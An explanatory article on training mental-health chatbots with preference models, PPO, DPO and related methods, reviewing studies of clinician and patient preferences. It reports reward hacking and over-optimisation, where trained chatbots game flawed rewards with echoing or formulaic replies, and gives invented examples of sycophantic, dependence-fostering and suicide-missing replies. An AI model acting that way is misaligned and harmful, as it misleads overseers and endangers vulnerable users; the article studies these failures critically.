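# Training a Mental-Health Chatbot with a Preference Model and PPO: Methods, Safety Failures and Evaluation

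## How preference training works, and what therapy asks of it

A mental-health chatbot is a program that talks with people, mostly in text, about their moods, worries or symptoms. Clinical researchers have built some to deliver a particular kind of therapy. Others are general assistants or companion apps that people use for the same purpose, whether or not their makers intended it. Recent ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model generates text by predicting one token after another.

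After that first training, a language model is still a poor conversational partner. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and continues the pattern with the same question about Germany and Italy. During post-training, developers train the model to answer, and to do so in a certain manner. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from this phase.

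A large part of what a therapist offers is manner, such as how warmly or directly to speak and when to ask or wait. Nobody can write that down as a formula, but people can read two replies and say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on such judgements. A separate model, the preference model (many papers say "reward model"), learns to predict people's choices and gives any reply a score. This score is the reward, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies that raise it. Much of what goes wrong with chatbots trained this way happens because the score is only an estimate of what certain people preferred when they read certain replies.

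### Three stages

The classic method comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors using a screening test and turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI then used the same method, with small changes, for ChatGPT.

They began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate the answers token by token. A therapy chatbot would need a large collection of replies by good therapists. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) explain in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* that such a collection barely exists because client privacy makes most real sessions unavailable and therapists' replies vary in quality with their training and experience.

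Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a preference model on the rankings. This approach is appealing largely because judging an answer takes less time and skill than writing one.

For the reinforcement learning, the team used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The chatbot wrote replies, the preference model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the chatbot based on the scores. Contractors don't have to read anything during this loop, so their judgement reaches the chatbot only through the scores. A team can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

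Supervised fine-tuning shows the model one specific reply to copy. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, works on the response as a whole, as Lambert puts it, and also gives negative feedback about the kinds of response to avoid. Developers use this to make a model warmer or blunter, even in conversations unlike any in the demonstrations.

Contractors preferred the outputs of a preference-trained InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is evidence that the preferences carry over to similar people, but not that they carry over to patients. Chat also accounted for only 8.4% of the prompts in the comparison data. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model with the stated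 preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. For a therapy chatbot, the group might be crowd workers, users, patients, psychotherapists or another language model, and there is little reason to expect all of them to choose the same replies.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday. She has never cared about me." The chatbot produces two candidate replies. Reply A is "That sounds painful. Can you think of a time when she did show that she cared?" Reply B is "I'm so sorry. You deserve a sister who values you." A rater picks A.

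To turn many such choices into a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired contests. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins more often, though not always. If r(x, y) stands for the score of reply y to message x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

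The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The preference model is itself a language model, usually a copy of the one from the first stage, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. Developers train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means making this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

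Say the preference model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Training on this pair pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater had picked B, the probability of the observed choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores towards each other more than twice as strongly.

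The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A score of 1.2 means that a reply is rated better than one scoring 0.4, not that it is good or safe. The loss also cannot record that both replies in a comparison are inadequate. If both miss something important, one still wins, and the preference model learns to score it higher.

The score also averages over raters. A gap of 0.8 would be expected if about seven raters in ten chose A. The other three may have disliked being questioned while upset, or one of them may have been a psychiatric nurse who saw a reason for concern that the rest had missed. The data record these votes identically, and each one moves the fitted score by the same amount.

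### One PPO update, step by step

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible reply. PPO changes these probabilities a little at a time, in a loop that involves four models: the policy, the preference model, a value model (described below), and the reference model (π_ref), which is a frozen copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning.

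The loop begins with sampling, in which the policy receives a batch of messages and writes replies to them. Suppose it answers the message about the birthday with reply A, and the preference model gives that reply a score of 1.2.

From the score the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. The penalty compares how probable the reply is under the two models and multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by a constant, β:

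reward after penalty = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

If reply A is 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1, which reduces the reply's score from 1.2 to 1.1. The average of this logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. PPO implementations usually apply the penalty token by token. It is largest when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never write, and it protects against the gibberish and endless repetition that can result when optimisation exploits a flaw in the preference model.

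A reward of 1.1 is hard to interpret on its own, because some messages are so easy that almost any reply scores well. The value model, another network trained alongside the policy, therefore predicts the reward to expect. If it predicted 0.6, the reply scored 0.5 higher than expected, and this difference is called the advantage. In full PPO, the value model makes a new prediction at every token, so different words in one reply can have different advantages, but this example uses a single figure for the whole reply.

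Now comes the update. A positive advantage means that the tokens of the reply should become more probable, and a negative one that they should become less so. The danger is overdoing it on the basis of one batch. PPO keeps track of the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the reply was sampled, and it maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

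where A is the advantage and "clip" forces the ratio back into a narrow band around 1. Take ε = 0.2, so that the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Some token in reply A had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote it, and a first adjustment has raised this to 0.26. The ratio is 1.3. Unclipped, the objective would count 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Clipped, it counts 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, and PPO takes the smaller figure. Since the objective stays at 0.60 however far the probability rises, there is nothing more to gain from this token in this batch, and the push stops.

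The clipping rule is deliberately asymmetric. If the advantage had been −0.5, the unclipped term would have been −0.65 and the clipped term −0.60. PPO uses the smaller, −0.65, so the update still lowers the token's probability, because the policy has made a bad token more probable and should fully reverse that increase.

Lambert reports that the policy commonly writes a new batch after one to four such adjustments, and the ratios then start again from 1. Clipping therefore limits the size of each step but not the total change, which can grow large over thousands of batches. Only the KL penalty discourages that total change.

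### Where the penalty lets training end up

One can work out exactly where KL-penalised training would finish if the optimiser were perfect. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The optimal policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. To prove that π* is optimal, we can rearrange the objective into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

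Suppose this time that the raters preferred the soothing reply, so that B scores 1.2 and A scores 0.4, that these are the only two possible replies, and that the reference model chose B one time in ten. The ideal policy then gives B 23% of the time with β at 0.8, 45% at 0.4 and 99.7% at 0.1. The raters' preference for B is a mild seven in ten in all three cases, but a small enough β makes the policy give B almost every time.

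Under this formula, a reply that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero however high its score, which is why the demonstrations in the first stage matter so much. The KL penalty does help against over-optimisation, meaning training past the point where a higher reward still means better replies, but it contains no information about which replies are better. It pulls towards the reference model whether or not that model behaved well, so if the reference model tended to pass over hints of suicide, staying close to it preserves the habit.

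### GRPO, DPO and KTO

Three other methods come up often in work on therapy chatbots and on language models generally. They share most of their parts with PPO.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does not use a value model. The policy generates several replies to the same message, and each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the best reply has an advantage of 1.6 and the worst has −1.1. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio, and the standard version also keeps the KL penalty.

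Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reinforcement learning altogether. It starts from the formula for π* and reads it backwards: if every reward implies an ideal policy, then every policy implies a reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the step that makes this practical. The rescaling term in the formula is a sum over all possible replies, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for two replies to one message and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the Bradley-Terry loss with log-probability ratios in place of scores:

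loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)) − β · log(π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x))).

A developer can minimise this loss directly on a file of preference pairs. In the method's basic form, however, the policy generates no text during training, so nobody scores the new behaviours it acquires.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on individual replies, each labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. The label can come from a user pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training raises the probability of desirable replies relative to the reference model and lowers that of undesirable ones, with separate weights for the two kinds. *KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, reports results that match or beat those of pair-based methods. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends the method where feedback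 is scarce or lopsided. Live products often produce such feedback. In a therapy app, each rating records whether one person liked one reply at that moment.

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of post-training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but not KTO, as the three key parts of a modern recipe, and describes GRPO as widely used. Lambert, in the November 2026 edition, writes that DPO remains common in leading models because it is simple, although reinforcement learning did slightly better in several comparisons. PPO was the usual choice when ChatGPT appeared, but developers now also use methods derived from it. Recipes now have far more than three stages, and in most popular datasets for DPO-style training, a strong language model rather than a person chooses the better response in each pair.

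Lambert also judges that the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. That seems right for therapy, and it makes the choice of people or models to compare responses more important than the choice of optimiser.

### What a clinician does

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is one of the most studied talking therapies, and its structure makes it a natural model for a chatbot. CBT assumes that distress depends on how people interpret events as well as on the events themselves. A CBT therapist would call "She forgot my birthday, so she has never cared about me" an automatic thought. Therapist and patient learn to notice such thoughts, weigh the evidence for and against them, try out different behaviour between sessions, and review what happened. The treatment runs for a limited number of sessions and aims to relieve symptoms and leave the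 patient able to use these skills alone.

Supervisors grade therapists with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which scores eleven skills from 0 to 6. The skills include guided discovery (asking questions that let patients reach a conclusion themselves), a strategy for change, and homework. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale for chatbots. The scale applies to whole sessions, and Huang and colleagues argue that competence in therapy emerges over many turns and not in isolated responses.

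In a risk assessment, by contrast, the clinician needs to find out how much danger a person is in, from themselves or someone else, and what has to happen next. The clinician asks directly about thoughts of suicide and then, depending on the answer, about any plan, access to the means, intent, earlier attempts, and what has kept the person safe so far. The clinician also looks for signs of abuse or psychosis, and for whether the person can still eat, sleep and look after themselves. Based on these findings, the clinician decides how urgently the person needs help, which may range from a written safety plan and an appointment next week to emergency care the same day.

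In standard preference training, as Lambert describes it, each user message comes from a dataset and the episode ends with the model's reply. The reward therefore doesn't reflect how the user would have responded. A question that annoys the user at first but helps twenty minutes later gets no credit for that help. Developers can score whole conversations instead, but comparing single replies takes fewer resources and remains the norm.

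Much clinical work looks unattractive in a single reply. Reply A, about the sister, gently disputes what the user has just said, while Reply B takes the user's side. A rater who spends half a minute on the comparison could easily find B kinder, and so could the user. Questions about risk have the same problem. Most people who write that they are exhausted and can't see the point any more are not about to harm themselves, so in most comparisons a direct question about suicide will look heavy-handed next to a sympathetic paragraph about burnout. The question is still worth asking because a minority will answer yes.

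Therapists also set limits that look unhelpful next to a reply that simply gives the person what they asked for. They end sessions on time, decline to advise on doses they are not qualified to prescribe, and do not become the patient's friend. A CBT therapist works towards the end of treatment from the start, so a patient who no longer needs to come is a success, but that patient counts as a loss under any measure based on how often users return.

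Better instructions for raters can fix part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues worked with experts in social work and psychiatry on seven principles for judging a counselling reply. Four cover basics such as empathy and clarity. Under the other three, a reply should help clients explore their own thoughts, support their autonomy, and fit the stage of change they have reached. A rater who applied those three would have good reason to choose reply A. But the principles still apply to one reply to one message, and some duties can't be assessed from a single exchange.

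Omissions are the hardest case for preference training. Huang and colleagues flag four kinds of unsafe behaviour in a session: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, failing to address a crisis or imminent risk, failing to address abuse, and failing to address functional impairment, meaning difficulty with everyday activities. The last three are omissions. The preference model learns from differences between the replies being compared, so if neither reply asks a necessary question, the pair contains no example of asking it, however expert the raters are.

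### Sycophancy, dependence and crisis disclosure

Three terms name the failures that matter most here. The exchanges that illustrate them are invented.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user where an accurate or caring reply would not. For example, a man writes that after one argument at dinner he has drafted a message cutting off his whole family, and he asks what the chatbot thinks of it. With only his account of one evening, the chatbot answers, "It's honest and brave. You're finally putting yourself first." A therapist might have said that he sounded badly hurt, and asked what he hoped would happen after he sent it. Therapists validate feelings all the time, but a sycophantic chatbot endorses a conclusion or a plan because the user holds it. Preference data that favour a supportive tone over accuracy can strengthen this tendency, as they may have done in an update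 to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025.

Dependence is reliance on the chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other people and care. For example, a woman writes, "I cancelled on Priya again. You're easier than my friends, and I get shaky when I can't log on." The chatbot replies, "I'm always here for you, any time." Many raters would approve that reply, and it might do no harm to another person at another time. The problem is the pattern of use, which nobody can see in one exchange unless the user describes it, as she does here. A better reply would have addressed the shakiness and asked why seeing Priya felt like too much.

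A crisis disclosure is a direct or indirect sign of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse, psychosis or other acute danger. Direct signs are fairly easy to recognise, but noticing indirect ones requires knowing what to listen for. Suppose a user who has been low for months writes, "I've found a home for the dog and put all my papers in order. I feel calm for the first time this year." The chatbot replies, "That's wonderful! It sounds like a weight has lifted." A clinician would recognise possible preparations for death and immediately ask directly whether the person was thinking of suicide. The chatbot's reply is an example of under-triage, which means treating a case as less urgent than a competent clinician would. A cheerful tone makes this error easy to miss, both for the chatbot and for a rater without clinical training who is asked only which of two warm replies reads better.

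## Therapists' judgements as the reward: a preference dataset and two PPO runs

If raters without clinical training tend to pick the wrong reply, an obvious remedy is to have therapists choose instead. But their time is expensive, and most published work has used very little of it.

### PsyCoPref: expert principles, applied by GPT-4o

Zhang, Eack and Chen wrote their seven counselling principles to build a preference dataset called PsyCoPref. It contains 26,483 client messages, each with four replies from language models. Experts shaped the principles, but GPT-4o did nearly all of the judging. It scored the replies on each principle, and the researchers paired higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring ones. The training set has 34,329 pairs, though the messages could have produced almost 159,000, at six pairs per message.

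Preference models trained on these pairs choose the same reply as GPT-4o in about 98% of pairs held out for testing. One leading general-purpose preference model does so in 57.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4o labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs, so this large gain may not reflect better clinical judgement. If GPT-4o's scores favour, for example, a sentence structure unrelated to counselling, a preference model that learns the same bias will do better on the test. The researchers also kept only test pairs with a wide gap between the two scores, which removed the close calls.

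Two therapists judged 200 pairs and agreed on 87% of them. On the other 13%, any preference model can agree with only one therapist, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 93.5%. The 98% therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o, and agreement with therapists must be lower on pairs like these.

Even 87% agreement is high for this kind of work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI systems, reports 72–77% agreement among the contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT, not corrected for chance. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so 87% comes to about 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

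Agreement can be far worse when the task is harder. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have little in common, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context, so an average of their ratings would not represent any of these approaches.

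These results don't contradict the 87%, because choosing the better of two replies is easier than grading one reply on a five-point scale, especially if one of the two is clearly weak. But they suggest that therapists' agreement on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of their agreement about a crisis.

Only 529 of PsyCoPref's messages, or 2%, concern crisis and safety. If the test set has the same mix, a preference model could get every crisis comparison wrong and still score 98%.

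The researchers also used DPO to train a chatbot on the data. Its replies beat GPT-4o's in 87% of comparisons, but in only 77% after controlling for length, so part of its lead came from writing more. The result is evidence that the pairs can improve a chatbot's replies by this measure, but it doesn't establish what would happen in a long PPO run against the preference model.

### PRMB: judging replies late in a course of therapy

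Therapists need to know what happened in earlier sessions, for example when they review homework, but most tests of preference models use a single message or a short exchange, where this knowledge hardly matters. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 118 CBT cases of six sessions each, taken from published examples, textbooks and a synthetic dataset. At each of 13,893 points in these cases, a preference model receives separate summaries of the earlier sessions and the current one, along with the last few turns, and compares possible next replies.

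The preferred reply in each pair is the counsellor's own reply from the case. Ten language models wrote the rejected replies and were told to include a subtle fault. The faults are based on a list of 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

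About half of the items pair the right reply with one wrong reply. The rest are larger sets with four wrong replies, and the model must score the right reply above all of them. Of the 16 models tested, a general-purpose preference model had the best overall result, with 86.5% of the pairs right but only 67.0% of the larger sets. The weakest models got about 40% of the larger sets right.

Zhou and colleagues take this gap as a sign that tests on pairs overestimate preference models. Part of the gap is expected because a model that is right about 86.5% of pairs, with independent errors, would succeed on only 56% of the larger sets. The larger sets are still a better guide to training, because a policy under reinforcement learning produces thousands of replies, and each update makes it more likely to produce the ones the preference model scores too highly.

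If general-purpose preference models can recognise a counsellor's reply this often in the pairwise tests, their low score of 57.9% on PsyCoPref may partly reflect GPT-4o's particular way of scoring. The planted faults may also make PRMB's pairs easier to judge.

Six of the strongest models were best at spotting misbehaviour by the therapist, such as devaluing or judging the client, which they recognised in 85.8% of pairs on average. They were worst at spotting negative effects of the treatment, such as leaving the client with more problems or less hope, at 79.4%. Harm of this second kind tends to build up over many sessions.

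Training on single replies misses much of this harm. For example, a user with health anxiety might ask every evening whether a mole looks normal, and a chatbot might kindly reassure them every time. Each reply might win its comparison, but the repetition is harmful because reassurance relieves the anxiety for an hour and can keep it going for months. PRMB's summaries would at least let a preference model detect the pattern, although it still scores one reply at a time. Rewards that grade whole dialogues against clinical rubrics address the problem more directly.

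PRMB's right answers come from case material and its wrong ones from language models, so a preference model's general bias toward either style of writing can raise or lower its score. Zhou and colleagues also removed candidate replies with unsafe content, so a good score doesn't show how well a model judges dangerous replies.

The researchers checked whether a preference model's PRMB ranking predicts how well it chooses replies. Each model picked the best of 16 replies to new counselling prompts, and they measured how closely its picks resembled a reference counsellor's reply. These resemblance scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with PRMB, against 0.63 with a general benchmark. The difference is small, and resemblance to a reference is a weak test of whether a reply is good therapy.

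### Two PPO runs with no preference model

A 2025 Stanford course project had a psychologist score a chatbot's replies during PPO training and used the scores as the reward. The chatbot answered the same prompt every time. Over 50 steps, the reward rose from 0.2 to about 0.9.

So PPO can quickly adapt a chatbot to one clinician's judgement, at least on one prompt. But with a single prompt, the policy can get a high reward by repeating one reply that this psychologist likes. The rising curve doesn't show how the chatbot would answer anyone else, or how another psychologist would score it.

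The approach is also hard to scale. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A psychologist who spent one minute scoring one reply to each prompt would need more than 500 hours, and a second training run would need new scores because the policy would write different replies.

Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, used no human judgements in their reward. They chose the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, because it was small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers and keep its data private. They intended it to suggest replies to therapists, not to talk with patients. The training dialogues came from *In Treatment*, a television series in which actors play therapists and patients. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran PPO with a reward that added up five automatic measures. The last column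 of the table lists easy ways to score well on each measure.

| Part of the reward | How the program scores it | Weight | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text quality | Penalises repetition and meaningless strings | 1.1 | Write any short, fluent sentence |
| Emotional alignment | Compares the emotion label that the chatbot attaches to its reply with the label in the data | 1.2 | Always choose "neutral" |
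| Relevance | Measures similarity in meaning between the reply and the user's message | 1.1 | Repeat the message back |
| Empathy | Applies a classifier trained to detect empathic language | 0.7 | Use stock phrases of sympathy |
| Sentiment | Applies a classifier for positive tone | 0.7 | Sound cheerful |

The most striking result is the rise in emotion accuracy from 66.96% for the original GPT-2 to 99.34%. This accuracy is for the emotion labels on the therapist's own replies, most of which are neutral in the data. Zhang and Ive report that the model overfitted towards "neutral", and it could score highly this way with little understanding of emotion.

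They also found that the chatbot echoed its users. It sometimes answered "My ex keeps texting me, and I don't know how to respond" with "So you're not sure how to respond?" They suspect that the relevance measure had too much weight. A therapist might well say something similar once to show that they had listened, but a reward for similarity favours this kind of reply every time.

GPT-4o-mini graded 100 replies from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The average grade was 1.06 for the original GPT-2, 1.66 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.72 after PPO. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and the final model was still near the bottom of the scale. Zhang and Ive inspected some of the grades by hand and thought that GPT-4o-mini had marked about 20 replies too low, but correcting those grades would change these results only a little.

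The other results are BLEU and ROUGE scores, which measure how many words or short runs of words a reply shares with a reference reply, here the line from the script. PPO raised ROUGE-1, which counts single words, from 0.116 to 0.140, and BLEU from 0.0108 to 0.0111. On a second dataset of emotional-support conversations, ROUGE-1 rose slightly and BLEU fell.

An invented example shows why such scores are of little use for judging whether a chatbot handles crises well. Suppose the reference reply is "Are you thinking about ending your life?" The reply "Are you thinking about changing your life?" shares six of its seven words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86. "Have you had thoughts of suicide?" shares only "you" and gets 0.15. ROUGE-1 therefore ranks the reply that misses the danger above the one that asks the necessary question.

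The sentiment measure carries a similar risk. It would reward a cheerful answer to someone who has just found a new home for their dog and put their papers in order, which can be warning signs of suicide.

### How over-optimisation works

The echoing replies are a simple case of a policy exploiting a flaw in its reward. Continued training on the flawed reward leads to over-optimisation, a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

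Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large preference model from the InstructGPT project instead and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with this model and trained smaller preference models, the proxies, on the labels. They then ran PPO against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

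At first both rose. After a while the gold reward peaked and began to fall, although the proxy's score went on rising. The curve followed a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, then

gold reward = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, and the starting model has a gold reward of 0. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The gold reward then peaks at 1.8, when d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence about 20. If the formula still held much further out, the gain would be gone at a divergence of about 148, and the chatbot would be worse than before training.

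Selection is part of the explanation. Every score combines the reply's quality with some error, so choosing the highest scores favours replies with large errors in their favour as well as good ones. If the errors are random and their variance is half that of quality, only two-thirds of any gain in score is real. Random error wastes effort but never makes replies worse. Quality can fall only if the errors are systematic, so that some kinds of reply consistently score too high and training produces more and more of them.

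More comparisons and a larger proxy both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to train one on a few hundred judgements from therapists. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL result may depend on their settings.

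Other training methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and its relatives, which have no separate preference model to exploit. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. This matters for PsyCoPref's chatbot, whose lead over GPT-4o depended partly on length. The problem also occurs when the reward is based on written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a rubric-based reward on medical questions kept rising after a separate quality measure had peaked.

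### Psychologists' preferences in a long training run

As of early December 2026, no published therapy chatbot appears to combine a preference model trained on clinicians' judgements with PPO. Several come close. *PrivMedChat* (2026) uses a learned preference model and PPO, but for general medical conversations. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) trains a preference model on pairs of emotional-support replies and then uses GRPO. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) describes a small model for acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT. Its developers gave up on GRPO after repeated training failures and instead used a method that learns directly from preference pairs.

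The nearest match comes from the digital health company Sword Health. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues used a preference model built from clinical psychologists' annotations, with about 30,000 training examples. They trained a 35-billion-parameter chatbot against it for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, using prompts from 10,000 samples of real conversations.

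MindEval provided a separate measure of quality. In this benchmark, one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another grades the conversation from 1 to 6. The preference model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Scores from two other LLM judges on the same conversations also rose and then fell.

The replies had become formulaic. By the end, about 60% began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Many restated the user's words at length, asked several questions at once, or offered a choice between two topics. When one user said prayer was all they could do about their stress, the chatbot praised prayer, listed the user's worries and asked whether they wanted to talk about something else. None of these habits is harmful in a single reply, and a psychologist comparing two replies might reasonably prefer one that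 shows some of them.

About half of the total drop across MindEval's five criteria came from the criterion for natural, unrepetitive language, while clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12 points. The run is therefore better evidence that training made the chatbot tiresome than that training made it dangerous. However, simulated patients and LLM judges may miss problems that a real patient or clinician would notice.

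Baldo and colleagues tried two fixes. They let the chatbot hold up to four turns of conversation with a simulated patient and used the average score of its replies as the reward, so that the preference model could detect the repetition. The MindEval score still rose and then fell. They also added about 15,000 pairs in which the reply with a bad habit was labelled the worse one, and retrained the preference model. The chatbot then developed mostly different habits that earned high rewards.

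The retrained preference model was 78.6% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with 78.5% before retraining. Both figures are far below PsyCoPref's 98%, which would be expected if psychologists' preferences are harder to predict than GPT-4o's. The held-out pairs also did not contain the odd replies that the policy later learned to write, so accuracy on them could not reveal this problem.

Changing the reward during training did help. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and looked for bad habits that the preference model was rewarding. It could add one new penalty to a list each time. A smaller model checked every reply against the list and deducted 0.5 for each habit it found. The MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, although the preference model's score was lower than in the run without penalties.

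Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only respond to habits that already appear in the chatbot's replies. It also instructs the language model to look for flaws that the higher-scoring replies have and the lower-scoring ones lack, so here too it misses a necessary question that no reply asks.

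## Empathy against safety: a study of patients' preferences

Patients may want something different from what therapists or GPT-4o would choose for them. For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. About a third were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the rest came from the study-recruitment website Prolific. Respondents ranked five qualities: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, respect for autonomy, and support for self-motivated change.

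Empathy came first for 62.7% of the patients. The other four qualities mattered to them too, since the average importance ratings for all five were between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. The researchers added safety as a sixth criterion because clinical practice requires it whether or not patients ask for it.

### From a survey to training data

The researchers turned 150 of the participants' questionnaires into patient profiles and had GPT-5 judge a chatbot's replies as each of those patients might. The participants never rated replies themselves. The researchers used 100 profiles for training and 50 for testing.

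The messages were 2,979 Reddit posts by people seeking help. The researchers set aside 600 as test questions, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote five replies to each of the rest. GPT-5 then played 50 different patients and ranked the five replies on each of the six criteria, and these votes determined a best and a worst reply. The researchers trained a separate preference model for each criterion on the resulting pairs.

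The safety labels therefore come from a language model imitating patients. Real patients in a crisis are not well placed to judge whether a reply fails to address the danger they are in, and there is little reason to expect a model imitating them to do better.

### A safety margin in the preference loss

Beikzadeh and colleagues combined the criteria using multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), an extension of DPO. The ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(β · Δ), where Δ is the difference between the log-probability ratios of the chosen and rejected replies.

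MODPO can train on empathy pairs in the same way while subtracting a margin, m, from the term inside σ. The margin is the safety score of the more empathic reply minus that of the less empathic one. With equal weights on empathy and safety, as in this study, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(2β · Δ − m).

At the start of training, Δ is 0. If the more empathic reply is also the safer one, with m = 2, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes hard towards that reply. If the more empathic reply is less safe by the same amount, m is −2, the loss is 0.13, and the push is about a seventh as strong.

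A large enough margin m reverses the preference. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and training reaches its optimum, Δ equals (e + m) / 2β, where e is the gap in empathy scores. When e is 0.8 and m is −2, Δ is negative, so the policy favours the safer reply even though most raters found it less empathic.

### What the win rates mean

The researchers compared seven models: the original Mistral, GPT-4o, and five versions of Mistral they had trained in different ways. For each test question and each pair of models, GPT-5 voted in the role of the 50 test patients. The table gives the results for the trained versions.

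| Training method | Empathy win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy with a safety margin | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| One loss that combines both sets of preferences | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the most empathic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Adding the safety margin lowered empathy by 16 points and raised safety by almost 15 points. These scores are average win rates against the other six models, so they don't measure the share of replies that are safe. A model can win a comparison by writing the safer of two dangerous replies. Because each comparison has at most one winner, the average win rate across all seven models can't exceed 50%, however safe they all become.

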